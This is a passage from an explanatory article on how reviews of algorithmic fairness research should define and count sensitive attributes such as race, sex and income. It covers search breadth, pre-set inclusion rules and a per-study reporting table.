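A narrow definition makes results easier to compare. Studies of women and men usually compare similar groups, but studies of "socioeconomic status" may not. The papers that Cercas Curry and colleagues found measured it by personal income, local unemployment, a country's economic output and restaurant prices, so an average of the gaps in such studies would mean very little.

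A narrow rule also keeps a review focused. Suppose 30 of a review's 60 papers concern race or sex, and researchers then publish 40 more that use hair colour to test algorithms. If the review includes those 40, the share on race or sex falls from 50% to 30%, and a reader might think researchers had lost interest in racial discrimination even though the number of papers on it had not changed.

A review's coverage depends mainly on the search, while its comparability and focus depend on how the reviewer groups the results. A reviewer can therefore search broadly and report separate totals for legally protected attributes, other attributes with evidence of mistreatment, and attributes that researchers chose only to test a method. This takes more work, but it keeps the income studies in the review and prevents studies of hair colour from distorting the figures for race.

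A narrow search still makes sense for a narrow question. A lawyer who wants to know how often credit models disadvantage groups protected by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't need papers about eyeglasses, and may not need papers about low wages either. But it would be a mistake to present the answer as a description of fairness research in general.

Whichever rule reviewers choose, they should settle on it before they see the results. Otherwise, a reviewer who expects to find that researchers neglect poverty could keep adjusting the rule until the count supports that conclusion. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* similarly advises researchers who test a system to specify in advance which groups they will compare.

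### What a review should report

Readers can recount the studies under a different definition only if reviewers publish enough detail. Reviewers should give their definition of a sensitive attribute, the dates and sources they covered, the exact search terms, and the rule for including a paper. They should also explain whether they counted papers, datasets or experiments, and list the borderline papers they left out. Simson and colleagues also published their data and code.

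The most useful part is a record of each attribute in each study. For four of the studies discussed here and earlier, it might look like this:

| Study | Groups compared | How the researchers defined them | Role of income | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVries and colleagues | Richer and poorer homes | Monthly household income | Sensitive attribute | Names objects in photographs |
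| Black and colleagues | Richer and poorer taxpayers | Tenths of reported income | Sensitive attribute | Chooses tax audits |
| Li and colleagues, Adult tests | Sexes and races | Categories in the survey | Outcome | Predicts incomes above $50,000 |
| Moorthy and colleagues, face images | People with and without glasses | Labels in the dataset | None | Groups similar photographs |

The third column matters because researchers can define low income in many ways. With the fourth, a reader can tell a paper that predicts income from one that tests how a system treats poor people. Two more columns could show which law, if any, protects the attribute in that kind of decision and why the researchers chose that attribute.

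The table in Cercas Curry and colleagues' review lists how each of the 21 papers measured socioeconomic status and whether the measure describes individuals or larger units such as counties. Nine papers used income, eight measured the status of individuals, whether by income or another method, and four did both. A reader who wants research on individual people's incomes can therefore narrow the 21 papers to four without repeating the search.
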